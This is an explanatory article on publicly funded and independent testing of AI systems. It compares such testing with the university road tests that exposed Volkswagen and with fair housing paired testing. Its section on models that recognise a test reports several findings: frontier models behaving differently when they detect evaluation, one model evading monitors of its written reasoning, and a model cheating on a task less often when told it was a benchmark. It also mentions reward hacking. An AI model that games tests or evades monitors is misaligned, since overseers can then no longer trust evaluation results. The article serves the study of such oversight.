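# Publicly funded testbeds and grants for independent testing of AI systems

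## What independent testing of an AI system requires

In independent testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the tester, rather than the developer, controls the methods, the interpretation of the results and their publication. The systems range from narrow tools, such as software that matches faces or reads medical scans, to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Governments, universities and non-profit groups have run such tests or built facilities for them, often with money from taxpayers or charitable foundations. Outsiders tested cars, housing markets and industrial pollution long before they tested AI.

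### Who tests AI systems in late 2026

Developers do most of the testing of frontier models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members build such models, describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first assess what dangerous things a model can do and then whether the safeguards against them are adequate. Outside assessors may confirm or supplement this work "where appropriate". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the outside assessors and found that most had no more access than an ordinary user. Those with more access usually worked under individually negotiated, confidential contracts and relied on the companies' goodwill for it and sometimes for funding.

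Until recently, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, mostly brought in reviewers to test finished models shortly before release, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of interviews by the news site TechCrunch. In September 2026, the heads of both companies promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first such evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic pays for the work directly, but says that pooled or government money would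 be better and that neither source exists yet.

Six evaluators from METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, moved into Anthropic in October. Anthropic has no veto over what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). OpenAI followed with its own programme in November, naming METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Safety researchers complained that the access fell well short of the September promise. One of them, Sydney Von Arx, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen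 the relationships.

The term "evaluation" covers testing by people with different degrees of independence from the developer. A developer's own staff can see everything, but they report to the people who want to release the product. A contractor such as Accenture is outside the company, but the developer chose it and can decline to hire it again. A tester funded by a government, a university, or a foundation with no stake in the product can report a bad result without losing a client, though it may still lose its access. The British and American governments' testing institutes are in this group because they are publicly funded. Transluce is harder to classify because it accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies the desks and devices.

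### Some terms

The *TEST AI Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines a testbed as "a facility or mechanism equipped for conducting rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" to find out what a tool or technology does, how well it does it and how secure it is. An example would be a laboratory that runs every vendor's speech-recognition software on the same recordings and machines.

An evaluation grant is money that a funder with no product of its own gives to a university or non-profit to test AI systems or develop tests for them. For instance, a science agency might pay a linguistics department to measure how well voice assistants work for people with regional accents.

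Sequestered data are test data that developers never see. For example, a hospital could keep 5,000 scans on its own server, run each company's diagnostic software there and return only a score. No company can train its software on those scans, so a good score cannot come from memorised answers.

A tester with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs, as anyone using a public chatbot can. Inside access also lets a tester examine the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), internal activations, training data or development records. For example, a tester might read the logs of a training run to find out when an unwanted behaviour first appeared. Brundage and colleagues use finer categories, including a "gray-box" level for partial views such as a model's written reasoning.

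### Fairness tests and safety tests

Suppose a chain of clinics uses an AI system to read patients' messages. The system passes urgent messages to a nurse and answers the rest itself. All figures in this example are invented.

A fairness test compares error rates between groups of people. The difference is called a demographic differential. The tester collects 2,000 messages that doctors have judged urgent, 1,000 from native speakers of the local language and 1,000 from other patients. The system misses 50 of the messages from native speakers and 120 of those from the other patients. The miss rates are 5% and 12%, a demographic differential of seven percentage points.

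This test required only black-box access to the system, but the tester needed two labels for every message, one for whether it was really urgent and one for which group its writer belonged to. If the clinics had never recorded the writers' first languages, the same test would have given only an overall miss rate of 8.5%, without showing the gap between groups. The groups also have to be large. With 1,000 messages in each, the margin of error on the gap is about 2.4 points either way. With 50 in each, it is about 11 points, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

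A safety test of the same system checks for rare or severe harm, and group labels are of little help. If the system recommends a lethal dose of a common drug once in 20,000 conversations, a tester who sends 2,000 ordinary messages has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A 95% chance of catching at least one such reply requires about 60,000 conversations, and someone with medical knowledge must check the answers. A chain that handles a million conversations a year should expect about fifty lethal recommendations.

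In practice, safety testers try to provoke failures rather than wait for them, which makes the search more efficient. But Brundage and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. A clean result may mean that the system is safe or that the tester did not look in the right place.

Deeper access reduces that doubt. It matters especially for frontier models, which have become better at detecting when they are being evaluated and may behave well in the test but badly afterwards. The evaluators Сизов describes want to study how a model developed as well as the finished model. Adam Gleave, who heads the research group FAR.AI, proposed comparing versions saved at different points in training to find out when a worrying behaviour began. As an example of what outsiders cannot currently determine, Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research cited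 whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training during that training. The public has to rely on what the company says about this.

Independent testing takes time. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out a plan for six people to spend four months inside OpenAI studying essentially one risk, that models subvert the methods used to align or control them. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Certification in aviation takes months, but outside assessors of frontier models have rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days, according to Brundage and colleagues.

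The difference is one of emphasis. A fairness tester trying to learn why the clinics' system misses more messages from one group may well need the training data, while a safety tester can find many faults using only the system's inputs and outputs.

### Five questions to ask of any test

How independent a test is depends on who pays for it, who chooses what to test, what access the tester has, where the test data come from, and who may publish the result and act on it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, gives the terms of one such test in unusual detail and shows that a test can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

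Transluce is fairly independent in how it is paid, with the reservation about computing costs already mentioned. Transluce and OpenAI chose the subject together, agreeing that Transluce would examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended). However, Transluce will see only a selection of those tests, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Developers can also influence the choice of subject indirectly. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to. One principle is that OpenAI should have time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published.

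Transluce's access to OpenAI's models lasts six weeks and covers a handful of them, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce may ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Much of the data will be OpenAI's transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, although Transluce can also run some tests of its own. A tester who works from the developer's records depends on those records being complete.

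Transluce has editorial control of its report. OpenAI may read it before publication and ask for non-public information to be removed, and Transluce may not publish anything about the internal-only models. In return, Transluce can disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether the redactions affected its conclusions. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version. The published terms give Transluce no power to delay or stop a release, so OpenAI and its board decide whether to act on the findings.

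An evaluator can have extensive access to a system and still lack independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among an evaluator's requirements, which means that it should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company financially or operationally. Accenture's position is hard to reconcile with the second condition, because Anthropic both pays it and supplies it.

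### Why the market may supply too little testing

A reliable test of an AI system is useful to many people who did not pay for it. If a hospital is considering buying the system, for example, the test helps the hospital, its patients, its insurer, the regulator, and competing firms that learn what to avoid. Whoever runs the test bears the whole cost. Economists call goods like this public goods and expect private firms to produce less of them than society would want.

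Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, work this out for benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In their model a system's score s is its true quality q, plus a systematic bias ξ (from leaked questions, for example), plus random noise ε divided by the validity B of the benchmark:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Higher validity means less noise, but it costs money because experts have to write, check and replace the questions. Let B be a benchmark's validity, V(B) the benchmark's value to society, I the investment in it and C(I) the cost. Society does best to invest up to the point where the next dollar brings a dollar's worth of benefit, or V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I). A private producer captures only a fraction α of the value, so it invests less, stopping where α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I).

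Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a benchmark that costs I million dollars to produce is worth 20√I million dollars in total to everyone who relies on it. The total value minus the cost is greatest when spending is $100 million. A producer who captures 30% of the value maximizes its own profit by spending $9 million.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that α is below one, and a sceptic could reply that developers do profit from credible tests. Brundage and colleagues expect a developer that passes a rigorous audit to gain an advantage with cautious customers. But they also see a disadvantage for developers that volunteer when others do not, since the volunteers pay for scrutiny that their rivals avoid. Some firms have also failed to keep their promises despite the risk to their reputations. NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study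 finds* (2026) covers an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

Esposito and Zhang give another reason why a single payment is not enough. A question can distinguish good systems from better ones only while its difficulty is close to what the best systems can manage, and only if developers have neither seen it nor tuned their systems to it. Easy questions stop being informative first. Their replacements must be harder, so fewer experts can write them, and the cost rises at an accelerating rate as models improve. SuperGLUE, a well-known language benchmark, lasted about eighteen months before systems surpassed human performance on it. Esposito and Zhang therefore call for independent governance, sustained public or quasi-public funding, and open procedures, which they argue make a test more trustworthy. They also call for protected pools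 of live questions, because publishing the questions makes a test less informative.

### The case for leaving testing to developers

Developers have a serious case against relying on outside testers. They know how they built a system and where it is likely to fail, and they have far more computing power, staff and specialised tools. Brundage and colleagues, who favour outside audits, concede that external assessors usually put in a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams. They also doubt that governments can hire and keep enough experts to do most of the auditing, and prefer private auditors under public oversight. Testing methods are also unsettled, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the field's independence.

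The other objection concerns security. Giving more people access to a model's weights creates more ways for someone to steal them, and a detailed account of how safeguards work can help people defeat them. Anthropic cites both misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

The conflict of interest remains despite both objections. The team that knows a system best may also be under pressure to approve it by the launch date, and government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that such teams missed and that developers then fixed before release. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which joins nine countries and the European Union, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. As for secrecy, companies already open confidential records to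 financial auditors and hire outsiders to break into their networks, under strict terms. The security objection concerns inside access, so it has little force against a fairness test like the one at the clinics, where the tester sees only what a paying customer would see.

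## The university road test that exposed Volkswagen

In the spring of 2013, five engineers at West Virginia University tested three diesel cars with little more access than any owner has. They found that two of the cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Government agencies spent more than a year finding out why, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in its diesels to defeat the official emissions test. Nobody had asked the engineers to look for fraud, and they never found the software.

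### A small commission

The client was the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit that supplies research to environmental regulators. European Commission researchers had driven European diesels on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides (NOx, pollutants that help form smog) at four to seven times the legal limits on average. Carmakers were also selling diesels in the United States, where the limits were stricter. According to *WVU Emissions Research and the VW Saga*, a set of slides by Thiruvengadam, one of the five engineers, the ICCT expected the diesels sold there to do well and wanted to use them to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible.

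The ICCT issued its call for proposals on 7 November 2012, and the university replied on 22 November. The team proposed a budget of $193,662 with several options and received about $69,387. *West Virginia Engineer Presented VW Emissions Findings a Year Ago*, a Reuters story (Morgan, 2015), gives a figure of $50,000, which is too low if the team's own accounts are right.

The test's full cost was more than $69,387, because the team used equipment and skills that others had already paid for. Its laboratory was founded with federal money in 1989. *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016) recounts that the team first planned to work in West Virginia and Florida but moved to southern California to find suitable cars. There, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, tested the two Volkswagens in its own certification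 laboratory.

The laboratory's experience with portable equipment went back to an earlier scandal. In 1998 several makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties after federal officials found that their engines met the limits during testing but switched off their emission controls in normal highway driving. An Associated Press story in Claims Journal credits the West Virginia laboratory with discovering this. The university's own statement in WVU Today says only that the laboratory had a contract for on-road testing and built the first mobile on-board system for diesels. Morgan likewise describes the portable equipment as a product of the settlement, so the laboratory probably supplied the testing method but did not discover the practice.

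### The same cars in the laboratory and on the road

In the official American test, a car runs in place on a set of rollers called a chassis dynamometer. A driver follows a fixed speed schedule, FTP-75, while instruments analyse the exhaust. The NOx limit for these cars was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.044 grams per kilometre.

For the road tests, the engineers loaded each car with a smaller version of the laboratory equipment and a generator or battery pack to power it. The equipment measured NOx and other gases at the tailpipe and recorded data from the engine's computer. The engineers drove five routes: a Los Angeles highway, the downtowns of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a mountain road. The Los Angeles city route included some of the streets on which regulators had based the official schedule in the 1970s. The results are in Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014),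 *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*.

| Car | NOx control | Official cycle, CARB laboratory | Five road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | Trap that stores NOx and periodically converts it | 0.022 g/km, half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | Urea solution injected into the exhaust | 0.016 g/km, about a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
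| BMW X5 | Urea solution injected into the exhaust | Not tested there | At or below the limit, but about 10 times over on the mountain road |

On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it had on the rollers.

The team had good reasons to trust the numbers. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the engineers had checked the portable equipment's accuracy by running it alongside CARB's instruments with the Passat on the rollers. They made the road measurements with warm engines, which should have made the results look better, because the official cycle includes a cold start, when emissions are usually higher. The BMW met the limit on four of the five routes with the same equipment, which shows that the method did not inflate every reading and that a diesel could meet the American limit in traffic.

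Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars they tested, which they called Vehicles A, B and C without naming the makers. In October, ICCT (2014) combined their data with European road tests to cover 15 cars and 97 trips.

### Why repeating the official test could not catch the cheat

In MPR News' *How a little lab in West Virginia caught Volkswagen's big cheat*, John German of the ICCT explained that a defeat device lets the car's computer detect whether the car is on the official test cycle and change how the emission controls work when it is not. The official test is easy to recognise because the speed follows a published schedule and the car stays in place, so the steering wheel hardly moves. Volkswagen's software checked for signs like these, running the emission controls fully when they matched the test and cutting them back otherwise.

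Thiruvengadam suggests that Volkswagen wanted to keep its diesels affordable, avoid warranty claims and hide how much urea the cars needed. Daniel Carder, who ran the laboratory, told Morgan that cutting emissions might also have reduced fuel economy.

CARB ran the official cycle twice with the Jetta and three times with the Passat. More runs would not have exposed the software, because repetition averages out random error and the software made every run wrong in the same direction, like the bias ξ in Esposito and Zhang's equation. Better instruments would only have measured the misleading result more precisely. A tester had to drive the car in a way that the software did not detect as a test. Carder and colleagues later proposed that regulators use "surprise" or regularly changed driving cycles and measure cars on the road. Sequestered test data protect against gaming on the same principle.

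The gap between laboratory and road did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because an engineer could reasonably have suspected poor design. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle, the Passat averaged six times the NOx limit but met it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Urea systems are known to work poorly in slow traffic, when the exhaust is cool. The Jetta emitted more NOx whenever it was burning soot out of its particle filter.

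### From the report to the admission

The team presented its data at a public workshop on 30 March 2014, where Volkswagen questioned the findings. The team delivered its report on 15 May. CARB and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also received the results. German suspected a defeat device at once, but did not want to accuse a company without being certain.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. Oliver Schmidt, its head of environmental compliance in the United States, responded to the report in an internal email that Thiruvengadam quotes: "It should first be decided whether we are honest." In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall, which the EPA said brought little improvement.

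CARB did most of the work in these months to find out what was causing the high emissions. Thiruvengadam wrote in his slides that his team "did not find any defeat devices" and that data from three cars could not have identified one. CARB and the EPA also had a power that the university lacked, since Volkswagen needed their approval to sell its 2016 diesels. According to Claims Journal, the company acknowledged the software only when the agencies refused approval. Volkswagen engineers admitted it to CARB on 3 September 2015, and the two agencies formally accused the company on 18 September, citing the university's research.

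Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, on top of civil settlements of up to $14.7 billion over its two-litre cars. The laboratory received none of this money. By 2017 the lab had used the same combination of road and laboratory tests on five Fiat Chrysler vehicles, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017).

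### What made the test effective

Anyone can buy or borrow a car without asking its maker, so Volkswagen could not refuse the team access or choose which cars it tested. The law also limited emissions in grams per mile, so a high reading raised the question of whether the company had broken the law. Thiruvengadam told MPR News that the team had expected to write some journal papers and would have been happy if three people read them.

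The regulators' power to withhold approval may have mattered most. The findings had been public for almost a year and a half before the scandal, but publication had led to a recall that barely worked. Carder told Morgan he was surprised by the sudden fuss.

The laboratory had ties to the industry. It depends on contracts worth $3 million to $4 million a year, some of them from companies, and many of its former students work for manufacturers. But the client for this study did not sell cars, and CARB could check the measurements.

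### AI models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test *evaluation awareness*. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes it from *evaluation invariance*, which is how consistently the model behaves whether or not it takes the situation for a test. Invariance matters more to a safety tester, since a Volkswagen whose software stayed in test mode on the road would have run cleanly there too.

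In November, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra. It reported more signs of evaluation awareness than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, takes the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. His worry is reasonable, but more evaluation awareness does not by itself show that the model behaves worse outside tests.

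Developers acknowledge the problem. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail and other crimes. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and Anthropic did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

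One small experiment on AI models comes close to the comparison between rollers and road. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same statement barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

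Anthropic's own figures are harder to interpret. According to cheema, Anthropic judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

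Volkswagen's cheat was deliberate. As German pointed out, someone had to write the code and then take cars out to check that it worked, so there were people who could confess. An AI model can develop a tendency to act differently under test during training, without anyone programming it, and the developer may not know. A regulator could then withhold approval for a year without learning the cause, because nobody at the company would know it. Investigators may need inside access to find it.

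Access to an AI model can also differ from access to a car. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* explains that the company offers GPT-6.2 Astra through its own services. An outside tester therefore cannot buy a copy and test it elsewhere. OpenAI can change the model during the test, and its terms of service may restrict testing. Models whose weights anyone can download are more like the cars, because a tester can keep a copy that the developer cannot change.

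Working with the developer has advantages, however. SecureBio, a group that assesses biological risks, got access to GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before its release, including a version without biological safeguards that no customer could have obtained. It found that an early version with some safeguards disabled rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, before the release. By comparison, Volkswagen took seven months after the university's report to announce a recall. But SecureBio could test only the versions OpenAI gave it.

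It is also less clear what would count as a road test for an AI model. The obvious candidate is ordinary use, but the developer holds most of the records of it. Apollo Research's plan to study how models behave when OpenAI's own staff use them comes close to a road test. A tester without such records has to imitate ordinary use so well that the model cannot tell the difference. There is also no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its users, as there is for emissions at 0.07 grams per mile, so a tester who finds a gap must still argue about how large a gap is acceptable.

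## Fair housing testers paid by federal grants

For decades, testers in the United States have posed as renters and home buyers to find out whether landlords and agents discriminate. They do not announce the test, because a landlord who knew about it could avoid discriminating until it was over. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which could tell the official test from ordinary driving, a landlord cannot tell a competent tester from any other customer. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has paid non-profit groups for this testing since the late 1980s. In 2025 and 2026 it cancelled some of the grants, delayed others and tried to redirect much of the money.

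### The grant programme

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids housing discrimination based on race, colour, religion or national origin, and Congress later added sex, disability and having children. Private groups did most of the early enforcement with very little money. Congress approved a $3 million pilot, the Fair Housing Initiatives Program, in 1987 and made it permanent in 1992. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and National Fair Housing Alliance give the grantees' account of the program in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in one of the lawsuits over the funding.

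On average, 62% of the money goes to enforcement grants, which pay for testing and investigations. Most of the rest pays for public education and for starting or strengthening local groups. An enforcement grant is worth up to $425,000 a year and usually runs for three years. From the 2024 budget, HUD made more than 100 awards to 85 organisations.

The law explicitly allows the grants to fund testing. Only groups with at least a year's experience of enforcement can apply for an enforcement grant, and HUD's regulations require testers to have training or experience. Testers and their organisations cannot have a financial interest in the outcome, compete with the business they test, or have had any affiliation with it in the past year. If the affiliation rule applied to AI evaluators, Accenture probably could not evaluate Anthropic.

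Many of the groups could hardly operate without HUD grants. In early 2025 a single enforcement grant covered about 85% of the Fair Housing Council of South Texas's $500,000 budget. The National Fair Housing Alliance counted more than 32,000 housing complaints in 2024, of which private groups handled 74% and HUD less than 5%. The complaint also quotes a study HUD published in 2011, which found that testing evidence appeared almost only in cases involving a grantee.

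### A paired test, step by step

In a paired test, two people who are alike except for one trait make the same request, and a coordinator compares how the landlord or agent treats them. Suppose a group wants to test an agent who advertises a two-bedroom flat for $1,500 a month.

The coordinator begins by matching the testers. She picks two women in their thirties, one Black and one white, with a similar manner, and gives each an invented job, income and household. Many groups make the Black tester's income slightly higher, so that a lower income cannot explain any worse treatment she receives.

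Both testers then follow the same script, asking whether the flat is available, whether the agent has any others, what the rent and deposit are, and whether they can see the flat. They visit a few hours apart. In a research study, the order of their visits is random.

Each tester fills in a standard form straight after her visit, without talking to the other tester. She records what the agent told her, which flats she saw and what terms the agent quoted, but not whether she thinks the agent discriminated. The coordinator then compares the two forms. If the agent told the Black tester at 11 a.m. that a flat was taken but showed it to the white tester at 2 p.m., the coordinator has evidence of possible discrimination.

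A paired test requires only that both people should have been given the same answer, so the coordinator does not need to know who deserved the flat. Error-rate comparisons, such as those in government tests of face recognition, need a correct answer for every case.

### Gross and net rates

A single difference between two visits may be due to chance, so researchers run many tests and count the results. In this invented example, a group tests 200 agents and records how many flats each agent mentions.

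| Result | Tests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| White tester heard about more flats | 56 | 28% |
| Black tester heard about more flats | 34 | 17% |
| Both heard about the same number | 110 | 55% |

The gross rate is the share of tests in which the white tester was treated better, 28%. The net rate is 11 percentage points, which is the gross rate minus the 17% of tests in which the other tester was treated better.

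The gross rate includes bad luck. Someone may have rented a flat between the two visits, or the second tester may have met a less helpful colleague. The net rate uses the reverse cases to estimate the effect of luck. If luck favours each tester equally often and no agent prefers Black renters, then all 34 reverse cases are luck, and so are about 34 of the 56 cases in the first row. That leaves about 22 cases of discrimination, or 11%.

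The second assumption can fail. Suppose ten of the 34 agents really preferred the Black tester, perhaps because they were steering her towards a mostly Black neighbourhood. Luck then explains only 24 cases in each direction, and 32 agents, or 16%, discriminated against her. The net rate would still be 11 points. So researchers often read the net rate as a low estimate of discrimination and the gross rate as a high one, although luck can also hide discrimination by making the testers' treatment look equal.

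With 200 tests, the margin of error on the net rate is about nine points either way, so the 11-point gap is probably real, but with 50 tests a gap that size could be due to chance.

Neither rate shows that any particular agent broke the law. To show that, a group has to test the same agent repeatedly or catch the agent in a plain lie. If an agent treats the testers differently on five occasions and favors the white tester every time, the probability of that happening by luck alone is 1 in 32. This is good evidence against an agent whom someone has already complained about, but weaker evidence if the group tested a hundred agents and picked out the worst.

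### The 2012 national study

HUD has commissioned a national paired-testing study of housing discrimination about once a decade since 1977. *Housing Discrimination against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012* (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013) reports the fourth, for which the Urban Institute ran 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. In each test, a white tester and a Black, Hispanic or Asian tester, both clearly able to afford the home, asked about the same recently advertised property.

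The minority testers were generally as likely as the white testers to get an appointment and hear about at least one home, but agents mentioned and showed different numbers of homes to the two groups.

| Testers | Renters told about | Renters shown | Buyers told about | Buyers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% fewer | 4.2% fewer | 17.0% fewer | 17.7% fewer |
| Hispanic | 12.5% fewer | 7.5% fewer | No significant difference | No significant difference |
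| Asian | 9.8% fewer | 6.6% fewer | 15.5% fewer | 18.8% fewer |

These are average differences, so cases in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in the net rate. Turner and colleagues also found that blatant refusals had become less common since 1977. A renter who sees nine flats and never learns about the tenth has no reason to complain, because the loss is visible only when comparing testers' experiences.

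The study probably understates total discrimination. It covered only the first contact between well-qualified people and landlords or agents about advertised homes. It could not measure discrimination that occurs when a landlord checks an applicant's credit or chooses between two applications.

### Whether testers can sue

To sue in an American federal court, a person needs standing, which means they must have been injured themselves. Testers never wanted to rent the flat, so a landlord who lied to them can argue that the lie did them no harm.

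In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court held that fair housing testers can sue if they are falsely told, because of race, that a home is unavailable, even if they never meant to rent it. Sylvia Coleman, a Black tester, had asked about flats near Richmond, Virginia, and was told there were none. Kent Willis, a white tester, was told there were some. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to tell "any person" because of race that a home is unavailable when it is available, and the Court held that this gave Coleman a legal right to truthful information. Willis could not sue on that ground because he had been told the truth. The Court also let the testers' organisation sue, because the landlord's practices had allegedly disrupted its counselling work and drained its resources.

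In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court weakened the part of the *Havens* ruling about organisations. It called *Havens* an unusual case, refused to extend it, and held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to investigate something it opposes. Coleman's own right came from the wording of the housing law, so testers of an AI system in a field without a similar law would have less to rely on.

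### A leasing chatbot

Some landlords now use software to answer renters' first inquiries. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, asked about an apartment near Chicago on the website of Harbor Group, which managed about 55,000 apartments. An automated leasing assistant replied that her voucher would not be accepted. She complained to Open Communities, a fair housing group in Evanston, Illinois.

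Over more than six months, the group investigated over 100 properties in several states and found the same blanket refusal. It sued Harbor Group and PERQ, the assistant's supplier, on 25 September 2023. The Fair Housing Act does not explicitly prohibit discrimination based on vouchers, so the group had to link voucher status to race. According to Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023), 78% of voucher holders in Illinois were Black. In every region where the companies used the assistant, Black people's share of voucher holders was two to ten times their share of the population.

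The group did not report using paired tests and had little need for them. The assistant applied a fixed rule to everyone with a voucher, so asking the same question at many properties was enough to reveal it. A paired test with a Black and a white voucher holder would have found no difference, since the assistant would have turned both away. The racial effect appeared only in the statistics on who holds vouchers.

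The parties settled in January 2024. Open Communities (2024) announced that Harbor Group had agreed not to refuse applicants solely because of their source of income, and to accept two years of monitoring. According to Evanston Now, a local news site, Harbor Group had to report voucher applications and denials in Illinois and seven other states, and PERQ promised not to supply any client with an assistant that automatically and illegally rejected voucher holders. PERQ's promise may matter more than the monitoring, because it covered landlords whom Open Communities had never investigated. The defendants admitted no wrongdoing, and the financial terms are secret.

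It is unclear whether federal grants paid for any of this, since neither of the group's announcements names a funder for the investigation. One mentions the group's HUD-certified housing counselling, but that is a different service. The case shows what a local fair housing group can do about an automated system, but it would be wrong to credit the grant programme for it.

### Swapping one trait in a language model's input

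Language models can make this kind of decision without a fixed rule that anyone could look up, so the paired comparison is useful again for testing them. The comparison is also easier to control than with people, because two testers are never quite alike and an employer who received the same CV twice under different names would notice. A model can process each version in a separate session, with no memory of the other.

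Karvonen and Marks (2025) used this method to test AI models for hiring bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They changed details such as the name on a CV to suggest a different race or gender, left the qualifications unchanged and asked models whether to interview the candidate. The models included several with downloadable weights, as well as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken.

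Telling a model not to discriminate had been enough to remove the bias in simple, artificial settings. Karvonen and Marks then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates now differed by up to 12%, and every gap favoured Black candidates over white candidates or women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

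The models' results differed between the simple and the realistic task, much as a car's emissions can differ between a test on rollers and driving on the road, although nothing suggests deliberate concealment in the models' case. Someone who ran only the simple task would have approved a system that discriminated in use.

For a yes-or-no decision, the difference between two interview rates equals the net rate, so it can also be zero overall when a model favours Black applicants for some jobs and white applicants for others. A tester should report the changes in each direction as well.

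The direction of the bias varies across studies. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities and qualifications. The models also favoured women, but gave Black men lower scores than comparable white men. The differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly one to three percentage points. The two studies used different models, prompts and CVs, so neither result shows how language models behave in general. An employer therefore needs a test of its own system, with its own instructions.

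Black-box access was enough to find these gaps. Karvonen and Marks reduced them to below 2.5% by editing the models' internal activations, which they could do only for models whose weights they had.

### HUD cancels and delays grants

On 27 February 2025, HUD cancelled 78 grants held by 66 groups. NPR's *HUD choked funding to enforce fair-housing laws* put their value at about $30 million, roughly half of the department's fair housing grants. HUD told the groups by letter that the grants no longer served the programme's goals or the agency's priorities, and that it was acting at the direction of the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit. HUD told NPR that it had to make sure grantees complied with the president's executive orders. It did not explain why it had cut some groups and not others. The director of one Ohio group, which relied on HUD for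 85% of its budget, laid off most of her staff.

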